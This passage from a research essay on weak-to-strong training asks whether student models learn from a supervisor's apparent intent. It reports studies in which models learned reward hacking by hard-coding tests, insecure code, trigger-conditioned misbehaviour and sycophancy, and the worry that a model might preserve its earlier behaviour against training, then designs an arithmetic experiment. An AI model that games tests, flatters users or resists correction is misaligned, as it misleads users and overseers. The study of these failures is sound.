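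The instruction has to describe the behaviour. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a placebo of similar length and style that said users often ask for code did not. In another test, the model learned to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. An instruction that described this pattern without naming the trigger prevented most of the effect, while the plain "malicious, evil" instruction was much less effective.

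In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that hard-coded the answer to the visible test. Some training prompts told it to write code that works only on that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model then solved more problems properly than before training, even though every solution in its training data was a hack. It had presumably learned the format and syntax from those solutions. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much worse.

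The same method reduced models' reliance on a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews, sycophancy in maths and toxicity in replies to online posts. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but it was far less effective when "Behave" was changed to "Respond".

### A reason or a condition

Of existing experiments, these come closest to testing whether learning depends on apparent intent, because the supervised answers stay the same while the text around them changes what they seem to be for. But a simpler explanation may be that the student learned to behave badly when the prompt asks for it and otherwise to behave as before. That wouldn't require any idea of what its supervisor wanted.

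Tan and colleagues propose a mechanism of this kind, in which instructing the model to behave a certain way makes that behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. In a simplified case with two possible answers, a training example raises the student's score for the supervised answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the student already gave it. If the student would hard-code a solution 2% of the time, 1 − *p* is 0.98. If an instruction raises that probability to 90%, 1 − *p* falls to 0.10. The instruction has changed the student's prior for that prompt, so the supervised answer no longer conflicts with it.

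Wichers and colleagues found supporting evidence. In four of their five cases, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better afterwards (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, Qwen-2-7B never hacked in response to the instructions before training, but they still helped prevent hacking afterwards. The instructions may have made hacking more likely but still too rare to appear in the samples, or surprise may not be the whole explanation.

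Inoculated models could also still produce the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues could bring out broad misalignment in inoculated students with a prompt that only described the kind of code the students write. Students trained on the teaching version of the insecure code behaved similarly. Wichers and colleagues found that two of six inoculated models complied more readily than uninoculated ones when asked for the unwanted behaviour.

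The placebo and the C# instruction rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which any extra text can serve as a condition. Both were also present throughout training and absent afterwards, but neither worked, so the meaning of the text matters. But a student can use that meaning to predict the next answer without inferring what its supervisor wants in general. Most of these instructions describe a behaviour without indicating whether the supervisor wants the student to keep it. The request for a lesson comes closer to stating a purpose, but it also makes insecure code more predictable, so it doesn't separate the two explanations either.

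### Telling the student how good its feedback is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (ECT; Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a condition in the prompt. It is based on the idea that developers may find it easier to describe the flaws in their feedback than to remove them. The method has four steps.

1. For each training example, write a short label that describes the evaluator, including its bias or weakness.
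2. Put the label in the prompt.
3. Train the student as usual on the flawed answers or rewards.
4. When using the model, replace the label with a description of a better evaluator that never appeared in training.

The hope is that the student learns how its behaviour should vary with the evaluator and extends that pattern to stronger oversight. Inoculation prompting tries to stop the flawed training from affecting the model's later behaviour, whereas ECT tries to use that effect.

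In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles written from four viewpoints between strongly progressive and strongly conservative, with each article labeled by viewpoint. They then tested the model with a label describing an unbiased evaluator, asking it for two articles on opposite sides of the same topic. Another language model judged whether the two were equally good.

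The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check users' answers to sums such as 4 + 3. The rewards depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*:

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "correct" | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | *s* |
| Model says "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

During training, *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the label showed it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. Because *s* averaged 1, a student that couldn't see the label earned the same average reward for endorsing a wrong answer as for rejecting it. A student that could see the label could learn that rejecting wrong answers earned more reward below 67% and endorsing them earned more above it. During testing, the label was 0%.

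For comparison, Harris and colleagues trained some students without labels and others with labels shuffled at random. The results (%) were:

| Student | Even-handed article pairs | Wrong sums endorsed | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| No labels | 49.8 | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| ECT | 64.8 | 21.6 | 73.8 |

(The figures for wrong sums appear to be shares of all sums, half of which were wrong, so the untrained model endorsed nearly every wrong answer.)

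ECT did better than the other kinds of training in both experiments, and the shuffled labels show that extra text alone wasn't enough. But the political result could mean that the student partly went back to how it behaved before training. The untrained model was more even-handed than any trained one, though it also refused more often. ECT may have tied each bias to its own label, so that an unfamiliar label brought back some of the earlier behaviour. The judge also came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues take the result to show only the direction of the effect.

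The sums are better evidence of a changed prior. The untrained model was already sycophantic, so the student must have learned from its training to reject wrong answers. However, training had already rewarded honesty more than agreement for labels between 33% and 67%, so 0% continued the trend and didn't require the student to generalize to a new kind of oversight. Even so, three of the nine runs never lost the original sycophancy.

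Harris and colleagues consider how ECT might fail on harder tasks. The labels could describe the evaluators wrongly, and the student would learn from the wrong description. A student might also recognise that no evaluator as good as the one described exists, and behave as it would for the evaluators it has met. More generally, a model may recognise what its training is meant to change and still preserve its earlier behaviour. Harris and colleagues expect a student to take even a hypothetical evaluator seriously to some extent, but they are unsure, and their experiments, which use small models on single-turn tasks, don't test this.

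## Experiments that would separate the two explanations

To choose between the explanations, an experimenter has to compare what the student learns when the supervisor gives an answer by accident with what it learns when the supervisor gives the same answer on purpose. Developmental psychologists have run experiments like this with infants.

### Infants who saw accidents

In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), 20 infants watched an adult produce interesting results by performing two-step actions on objects. The adult said "There!" to mark some actions as intentional and "Woops!" to mark others as accidental. The infants then tried to produce the results themselves, and imitated almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones.

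Infants who copied everything would have imitated accidents and intentional actions equally often. But these infants may have reacted to the word "Woops!" without understanding that the adult had made a mistake. In *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation*, Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues (2013) replaced the familiar words with two Greek ones, "ochi" and "nato", which meant nothing to the infants. For half the infants "ochi" marked the accidents, and for the other half it marked the intentional actions. Only the tone of voice was consistent, rising for accidents and falling for intentional actions.

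With these words, 37 infants aged 14 months showed no clear preference. Over eight trials, they copied the intentional action 5.41 times on average and the accidental one 5.05 times. Their age may explain this as well as the missing words, since the 1998 study included infants up to 18 months old.

Individual infants were more consistent. A month earlier, they had watched an experimenter make a toy animal hop along a board. They were more likely to copy where the animal went than how it moved if a house or tower stood at the far end, and more likely to copy the hopping if the board was empty. Infants who followed the apparent goal in this task also tended to copy intentional actions in the later one (a correlation of 0.46). Sakkalou and colleagues argue that a child who only reacted to particular cues would not behave consistently across tasks this different. By the same argument, neither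 would a language model that only responds to one particular phrase.

The infants had no strong prior about the unfamiliar toys for an action to overcome. In the Greek-word task, the toy worked only if the infant performed the intentional action, so infants could have learned from the toy which action mattered. This is less likely because they copied intentional actions about as often on the first trial as on the eighth.

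### The nearest experiments with language models

A short literature search found no equivalent study in which a language model trains on the same answer, presented in one case as a slip and in the other as a deliberate choice. The stated-purpose experiments in the previous section do not test this distinction, because they compare an unexplained answer with a requested one.

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) tests whether models can recognise people's intentions in cartoons and ambiguous real-world scenes, but not whether they use those intentions when they learn. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a method for robots that treats a demonstration as the work of an imperfect planner and infers the goal behind it. A robot built this way tracks intent by design, so it can't show whether an ordinary student model does.

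The closest language-model result is discouraging. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that made a false claim, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with several sentences warning that the claim was false. Across six claims, training raised the rate at which a large Qwen model expressed belief in the claim from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no warnings. When the model was given the documents with warnings in its prompt instead of being trained on them, the rate was only 15.3%.

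The model could therefore understand the warnings when it read them but made almost no use of them in training. The belief rate depended heavily on wording. It was 39.9% when the documents also gave the true story, and 0% and 7% for the two claims tested when the documents denied the claim within the sentence itself ("Ed Sheeran did not win"). In an informal follow-up on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored an outright denial but believed the claim less if the document named a known fiction author or quoted an expert who disputed it.

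An experimenter who marks answers as slips should expect that a student may understand the marks and learn the answers anyway, although a supervisor admitting a slip is different from a warning that a claim is false.

There is also evidence that training can make a student heed such marks. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that linked aliases to people, such as that *xyz* is Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings, one marking statements that always agreed with the answers and the other marking statements that never did.

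In a second stage, the model trained on new statements with no questions. It absorbed the statements marked with the reliable string more than the others, a small but significant difference across 20 runs. The strings had no meaning before training, so the model must have learned from the first stage which statements to rely on. An experimenter could use the same method to mark slips and corrections without familiar words, although this experiment tested reliability and not a supervisor's intention to change the model's mind.

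### One answer, two intentions

Suppose a supervisor writes 20 as the answer to 2 + 3 × 4. The standard answer is 14, because multiplication comes first. Someone in a hurry could easily add first by mistake and get 20. But many simple pocket calculators also give 20, because they carry out operations in the order the user types them, so a supervisor who wants a model to predict what such a calculator displays would write 20 on purpose.

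An experimenter could build a training file of 1,000 arithmetic problems. For 800 of them, such as 7 × 6 or 3 × 4 + 2, working from left to right gives the same answer as the standard order of operations. The other 200 are *mixed problems* like 2 + 3 × 4, where the two methods give different answers, and the supervisor works all of them from left to right. The experimenter then makes two versions of the file, an errors file in which the supervisor meant to follow the standard order and a corrections file in which the supervisor wants the left-to-right rule.

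Both files contain the same problems and answers in the same order. The slips and corrections therefore match in text, frequency, regularity and difficulty, and the student's prior opposes them equally strongly. Only a note in front of each answer to a mixed problem differs:

| Condition | Errors file | Corrections file |
|---|---|---|
| No note | (none) | (none) |
| Intention only | "This answer was a slip." | "This answer is intended." |
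| Intention and rule | "This answer was a slip. I worked from left to right." | "This answer is intended. I worked from left to right." |

In the two conditions with notes, the other 800 answers carry the note "This answer is intended." Both files in the last condition mention the rule, so a difference between them can't come from only one file describing it.

After training, the student answers mixed problems without notes. The problems should be new, because the student could have memorised the old ones, and some should be longer than any in training. Uptake is the share of problems the student answers from left to right, and the intent contrast is the difference in uptake between the two files. The longer problems test whether the student has learned only a pattern for short sums. For example, 2 + 3 × 4 − 1 × 5 is 95 from left to right and 9 under the standard rules, and a student that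 had learned only such a pattern would probably get neither.

Before training, the experimenter should put a few problems with their notes in a prompt and check whether the student treats slips and corrections differently. If it doesn't, it may not understand the notes, and the training results would be hard to interpret. If it does, a low contrast after training would repeat the gap that Mayne and colleagues found.

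The design also works for reasoning traces such as "2 + 3 = 5, then 5 × 4 = 20". For word problems, a script like the one Misra and colleagues used could insert an unusual step, such as the bakery's spare tray, into correct solutions. One copy of the file would describe the tray as a miscount and the other as the bakery's policy. The experimenter would count how often the student's own traces add a tray to new orders.

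In practice, a developer who knew which answers were slips would delete them. The notes let the experimenter control what the student can know about the supervisor's intentions.

### What each kind of student would do

For the files with notes, the three accounts of the student predict roughly the following:

| Student | Uptake on errors | Uptake on corrections | Intent contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
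| Imitator | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Prior-driven | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Intent-tracking | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The predictions are above 0 and below 1 because training is imperfect and students make arithmetic mistakes. Without notes, the two files are identical, so no student can treat them differently (see the section on what disagreement can reveal), and any contrast is noise.

Real results will probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose uptake is 0.30 on errors and 0.45 on corrections, a contrast of 0.15. If each answer came from one of the three kinds of student in the table, then

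uptake on errors = 0.10 + 0.80 × (share from imitation)

uptake on corrections = 0.10 + 0.80 × (share from imitation + share from intent-tracking)

Imitation would account for 0.25, intent-tracking for about 0.19, and the prior for the remaining 0.56. So the student would respond weakly to the supervisor's intention and still reject more than half of the corrections.

These shares describe the student's answers, not necessarily how it produced them. A student that gave the note a little weight on every problem could produce the same averages. So could a set of training runs in which about a fifth of the students tracked intent fully and the rest ignored the notes. The experimenter can check for the second pattern by examining the contrast in each run separately.

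The condition without notes would show which notes caused the difference. If uptake there is 0.45, the "intended" notes had no effect and the slip notes reduced copying. If it is 0.30, the slip notes had no effect and the "intended" notes made the student accept more corrections. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results give a reason to check this. When asked to name the people behind the aliases, their model did better on statements marked with a string it had never seen than on those marked with the reliable string. In that test, the unreliable string seems to have reduced the model's use of statements more than the reliable string increased it.

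### How many problems and how many runs

The experimenter needs enough test problems to tell 0.30 from 0.45. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a real difference of this size would show up in four out of five experiments, while a difference of zero would produce a false alarm in one out of twenty. The number of problems needed for each arm (each trained student, in the simplest case) is

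(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With 160 problems per arm, a measured contrast of 0.15 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.25. Detecting a smaller contrast takes many more problems, such as about 1,370 per arm to tell 0.30 from 0.35.

The formula assumes that the problems are independent. A student that answers 2 + 3 × 4 from left to right will almost certainly do the same for 3 + 2 × 4, so the test should vary the operations, the length and the wording.

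Even when the problems vary, one student answers all of them, and what it learns depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training examples. A student that happens to pick up the left-to-right rule will apply it throughout the test. Suppose uptake varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.15. Two single runs would then typically differ by about 0.21 through chance alone, which is more than the contrast the experimenter is looking for. Testing each student on a million problems would measure those two students precisely but wouldn't reduce the variation between runs.

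With this much variation and 160 problems per run, the experimenter would need about 17 runs for each arm, plus one or two more because the variation must be estimated. If the standard deviation were only 0.05, four or five would be enough. A small pilot study should measure the standard deviation, since nobody knows it in advance. Large variation is quite possible, because one run out of 16 produced most of the total gain in the random-reward experiments by Mao and colleagues. The 20 runs by Krasheninnikov and colleagues are a better example to follow than the single run common in studies of large students. They also drew new aliases, strings and data splits for every run, so their result doesn't depend on one particular draw.

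The design has five different files, because the two without notes are identical. Twenty runs of each would make 100 fine-tuning runs, which is affordable for small models but expensive for large ones. If runs on the errors file and the corrections file are paired, with the same random seed and order of examples, some of the chance variation should cancel out of the difference between them.

### Controls

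A copy of the student with no supervision shows how often the student already works from left to right. If it does so on 10% of mixed problems, an uptake of 0.10 after training means the labels had no effect. Another copy should train on just the 800 ordinary problems, in case further training on arithmetic changes its answers to mixed problems.

The random-supervision arm checks for side effects of training on wrong answers. The student trains on the same mixed problems, but with arbitrary wrong answers, such as 17 or 23 for 2 + 3 × 4. Wrong answers of any kind might weaken its arithmetic, and the random-reward experiments showed that uninformative training can strengthen habits a student already has. If this copy starts working from left to right on a fifth of the problems, the experimenter can't attribute that much left-to-right working in the other arms to the supervisor's rule.

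To check whether the student can learn the rule at all, the experimenter should also train one copy on the corrections alone, with no notes or other problems. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that a model's high-confidence wrong answers are often hard to correct through fine-tuning, so a student may keep answering 14 regardless of what it has inferred about the supervisor. If uptake of the corrections stays low in this control, low uptake in the main experiment is not evidence for the prior-driven explanation.

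More training would raise uptake, but the results of Burns and colleagues suggest that too much could make every student imitate its supervisor. The experimenter should therefore measure uptake at several points during training and report the contrast at each, instead of choosing one stopping point afterwards.

Assigning the slip notes at random would test whether the student connects a note with the answer it marks. In this version of the errors file, the 200 notes go to problems chosen at random from all 1,000, so only about 40 land on mixed problems. The number of notes is unchanged, but they no longer show which answers the supervisor regrets. If uptake falls as much as it did when the notes were correctly placed, the student has probably come to distrust the supervisor in general.

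Anchor labels come from mixed problems that the supervisor has confirmed. They would be 14 in the errors file and 20 in the corrections file. The experimenter can hold some back to verify that the files reflect what the supervisor wants. The experimenter can also give some to the student, clearly marked as confirmed, to see whether it reinterprets the remaining labels.

A few anchors may be enough. In the linear setting of *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how much the other evidence leaves unresolved, not on how many features the student has. In the arithmetic study, the only open question is which order the supervisor wants, so a few mixed problems could settle it.

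The experiment should also vary the strength of the prior. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* measures it by giving the model multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning and recording the probability of the answer it picks. An experimenter could do this for many problems, offering 14 and 20 as the options for 2 + 3 × 4, and sort the problems by the strength of the prior. Most models will give 14 a very high probability, but their preference may be weaker on 8 ÷ 2(2 + 2), which people read as either 16 or 1. If the prior drives the student's answers, the student should adopt fewer supervised answers as the prior gets stronger, and it should adopt slips and corrections at the same rate when the priors against them are equally strong.

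Finally, the experimenter should repeat the study with students of several sizes. The effect of the random strings first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones. A small student that shows no contrast may be unable to use the notes. Larger students will probably also be more certain of the standard rules, so the experimenter should compare sizes on problems where the students' priors are equally strong.

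### A student that only obeys the note

A large contrast might mean only that the student has learned to copy answers marked "intended" and discount answers marked "slip". In one sense this is what the supervisor wants, but a student that responds only to those words would miss corrections the supervisor expressed in any other way.

A note can also act as a condition, as in the inoculation experiments. The student may learn to answer 20 when it sees the note and 14 otherwise. On a test without notes, it would answer 14 after training on either file and look prior-driven. The experimenter should therefore test every student both with and without notes. If the two files lead to different answers only when the notes are present, the student has learned to follow the note as an instruction, but its answers without the note haven't changed.

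A note may also make the answer less surprising, so that training changes the student less, as Tan and colleagues proposed for inoculation prompting. The note "This answer was a slip" may make the student more likely to give an answer other than 14 even before training. That would lower uptake on errors even if the student did not model what its supervisor wanted. To control for this, the experimenter can measure the probability of 20 after each note before training and choose wordings that make it about equal. The notes that mention working from left to right should come closest to equal.

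The notes could also be random strings instead of words. In a first stage, the student could train on a different subject, such as spelling, where one string marks answers that the supervisor later confirmed and another marks answers the supervisor took back. The arithmetic files would then use the same strings as notes. The experimenter would also vary how often the strings are right. A student that had learned to obey a string would follow it however reliable it was, whereas one that used it as evidence should respond less to an unreliable string. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the second pattern, in that the difference between their two strings grew as the strings became more reliable. They suspect this happens because the training updates for related examples reinforce each other. A student could therefore pass this test without reasoning about anyone's intentions. The first stage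 also teaches the student to use such evidence, so success would show that it can learn to use it, not that it does so by default.

The infant studies probably offer the best reply to the objection. The experimenter could show the supervisor's intention in several different ways: a note, a job description that mentions pocket calculators, or a later message in which the supervisor complains about having rushed. If a student trained with some of these cues has learned to use the intention, it should also show a contrast with cues it hasn't seen. A contrast that appears with only one phrase would suggest that the student has learned to respond to that phrase.

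### Mistakes that look like a rule

A supervisor who works each of 200 mixed problems from left to right hardly seems to be slipping. Even with slip notes, a student might reasonably think that the supervisor is following a rule, and might adopt the rule because it is regular. People do make regular mistakes. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generate wrong answers that school students might give by linking each answer to a misconception and checking that the two are consistent. An experimenter could use their method to build realistic errors of this kind for other types of problem.

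To separate regularity from intention, the experimenter can set them against each other. In a new errors file, the supervisor answers 75% of the mixed problems from left to right and marks these answers as slips. The other 25% follow the standard rules and carry the note "This answer is intended." In a new corrections file, the supervisor wants the left-to-right rule but keeps falling into the old habit. Only 25% of the answers follow the new rule, marked as intended, and 75% follow the standard rules, marked as slips. For uptake from left to right, the predictions are now:

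| Student | Errors file | Corrections file | Intent contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the more common answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Prior-driven | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Intent-tracking | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A student that mistakes regularity for intention now gets a negative contrast, so the experimenter can't confuse it with one that tracks intent. An imitator that copied the answers in proportion to their frequency would score 0.75 and 0.25, a contrast of −0.50. The labels in these two files are no longer identical, so the files supplement the original pair rather than replace it.

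The experimenter could also ask the student, for each new problem, what the supervisor would write and what the supervisor wants. After training on regular slips, a student that tracks intent should answer 20 to the first question and 14 to the second. A student that answers 20 to both may have learned the supervisor's habit without separating it from the supervisor's aim.

### When there is no evidence of intent

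Without notes, nothing in the student's data distinguishes slips from corrections, so a contrast of zero doesn't count against any student. The need for notes also limits what a positive result can show, because ordinary weak-to-strong experiments don't include them. A student that used the notes well would have shown that it can respond to intentions, but it might have ignored its supervisor's errors in ordinary training for some other reason.

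The experimenter can narrow this gap by removing the evidence in stages. At first, every answer to a mixed problem has a note, then only one in ten does. Next, the notes are replaced by a single sentence about the supervisor's job at the start of the file. In the last version, the student has only the clues that real slips leave, such as working that contradicts itself. If the contrast disappears with the notes, intent-tracking probably explains little about the earlier results, but if it survives in the last version, intent-tracking becomes a much better candidate.

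### Results that would count against each explanation

If the student understood the notes when they were in its prompt and learned the rule from corrections alone, but still treated the two files alike, that near-zero contrast would count against the intent-tracking explanation. The evidence would be stronger if the notes also stated the rule, because the student would then have been told both what the supervisor did and whether it was deliberate. The result would apply only to that student and that kind of training, and a different wording might still work, as it did for the false claims about Ed Sheeran.

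The prior-driven explanation would be hard to defend if the student adopted most of the supervisor's corrections but few of its slips on problems where the student's prior was equally strong, and still did so without notes and with unfamiliar kinds of evidence. The student couldn't then be falling back on its prior wherever the supervisor disagreed.

If uptake is about 0.90 on both files, the student is imitating, and neither explanation applies, because both explain why students ignore errors. Low uptake on errors would be evidence against imitation, provided the student could learn the same answers from the corrections-only file.

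The hardest result to interpret would be a large contrast where the student's prior is weak and none where it is strong. It could mean that the student tracks intent only when its prior is weak. But an ideal intent-tracker could also behave this way, as the earlier calculations with a 99% prior showed. If "intended" notes appear independently on 95% of intended answers and 5% of slips, a student that assigns the standard rules 70% probability should switch after one note, while one that assigns them 99% should switch only after two.

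The experimenter could therefore add more marked answers to both files and measure uptake on the problems where the prior is strongest. If the student weighs the evidence, uptake should rise on corrections but not on errors. If the student follows its prior, uptake should stay low on both, and if it imitates the supervisor, uptake should rise on both.
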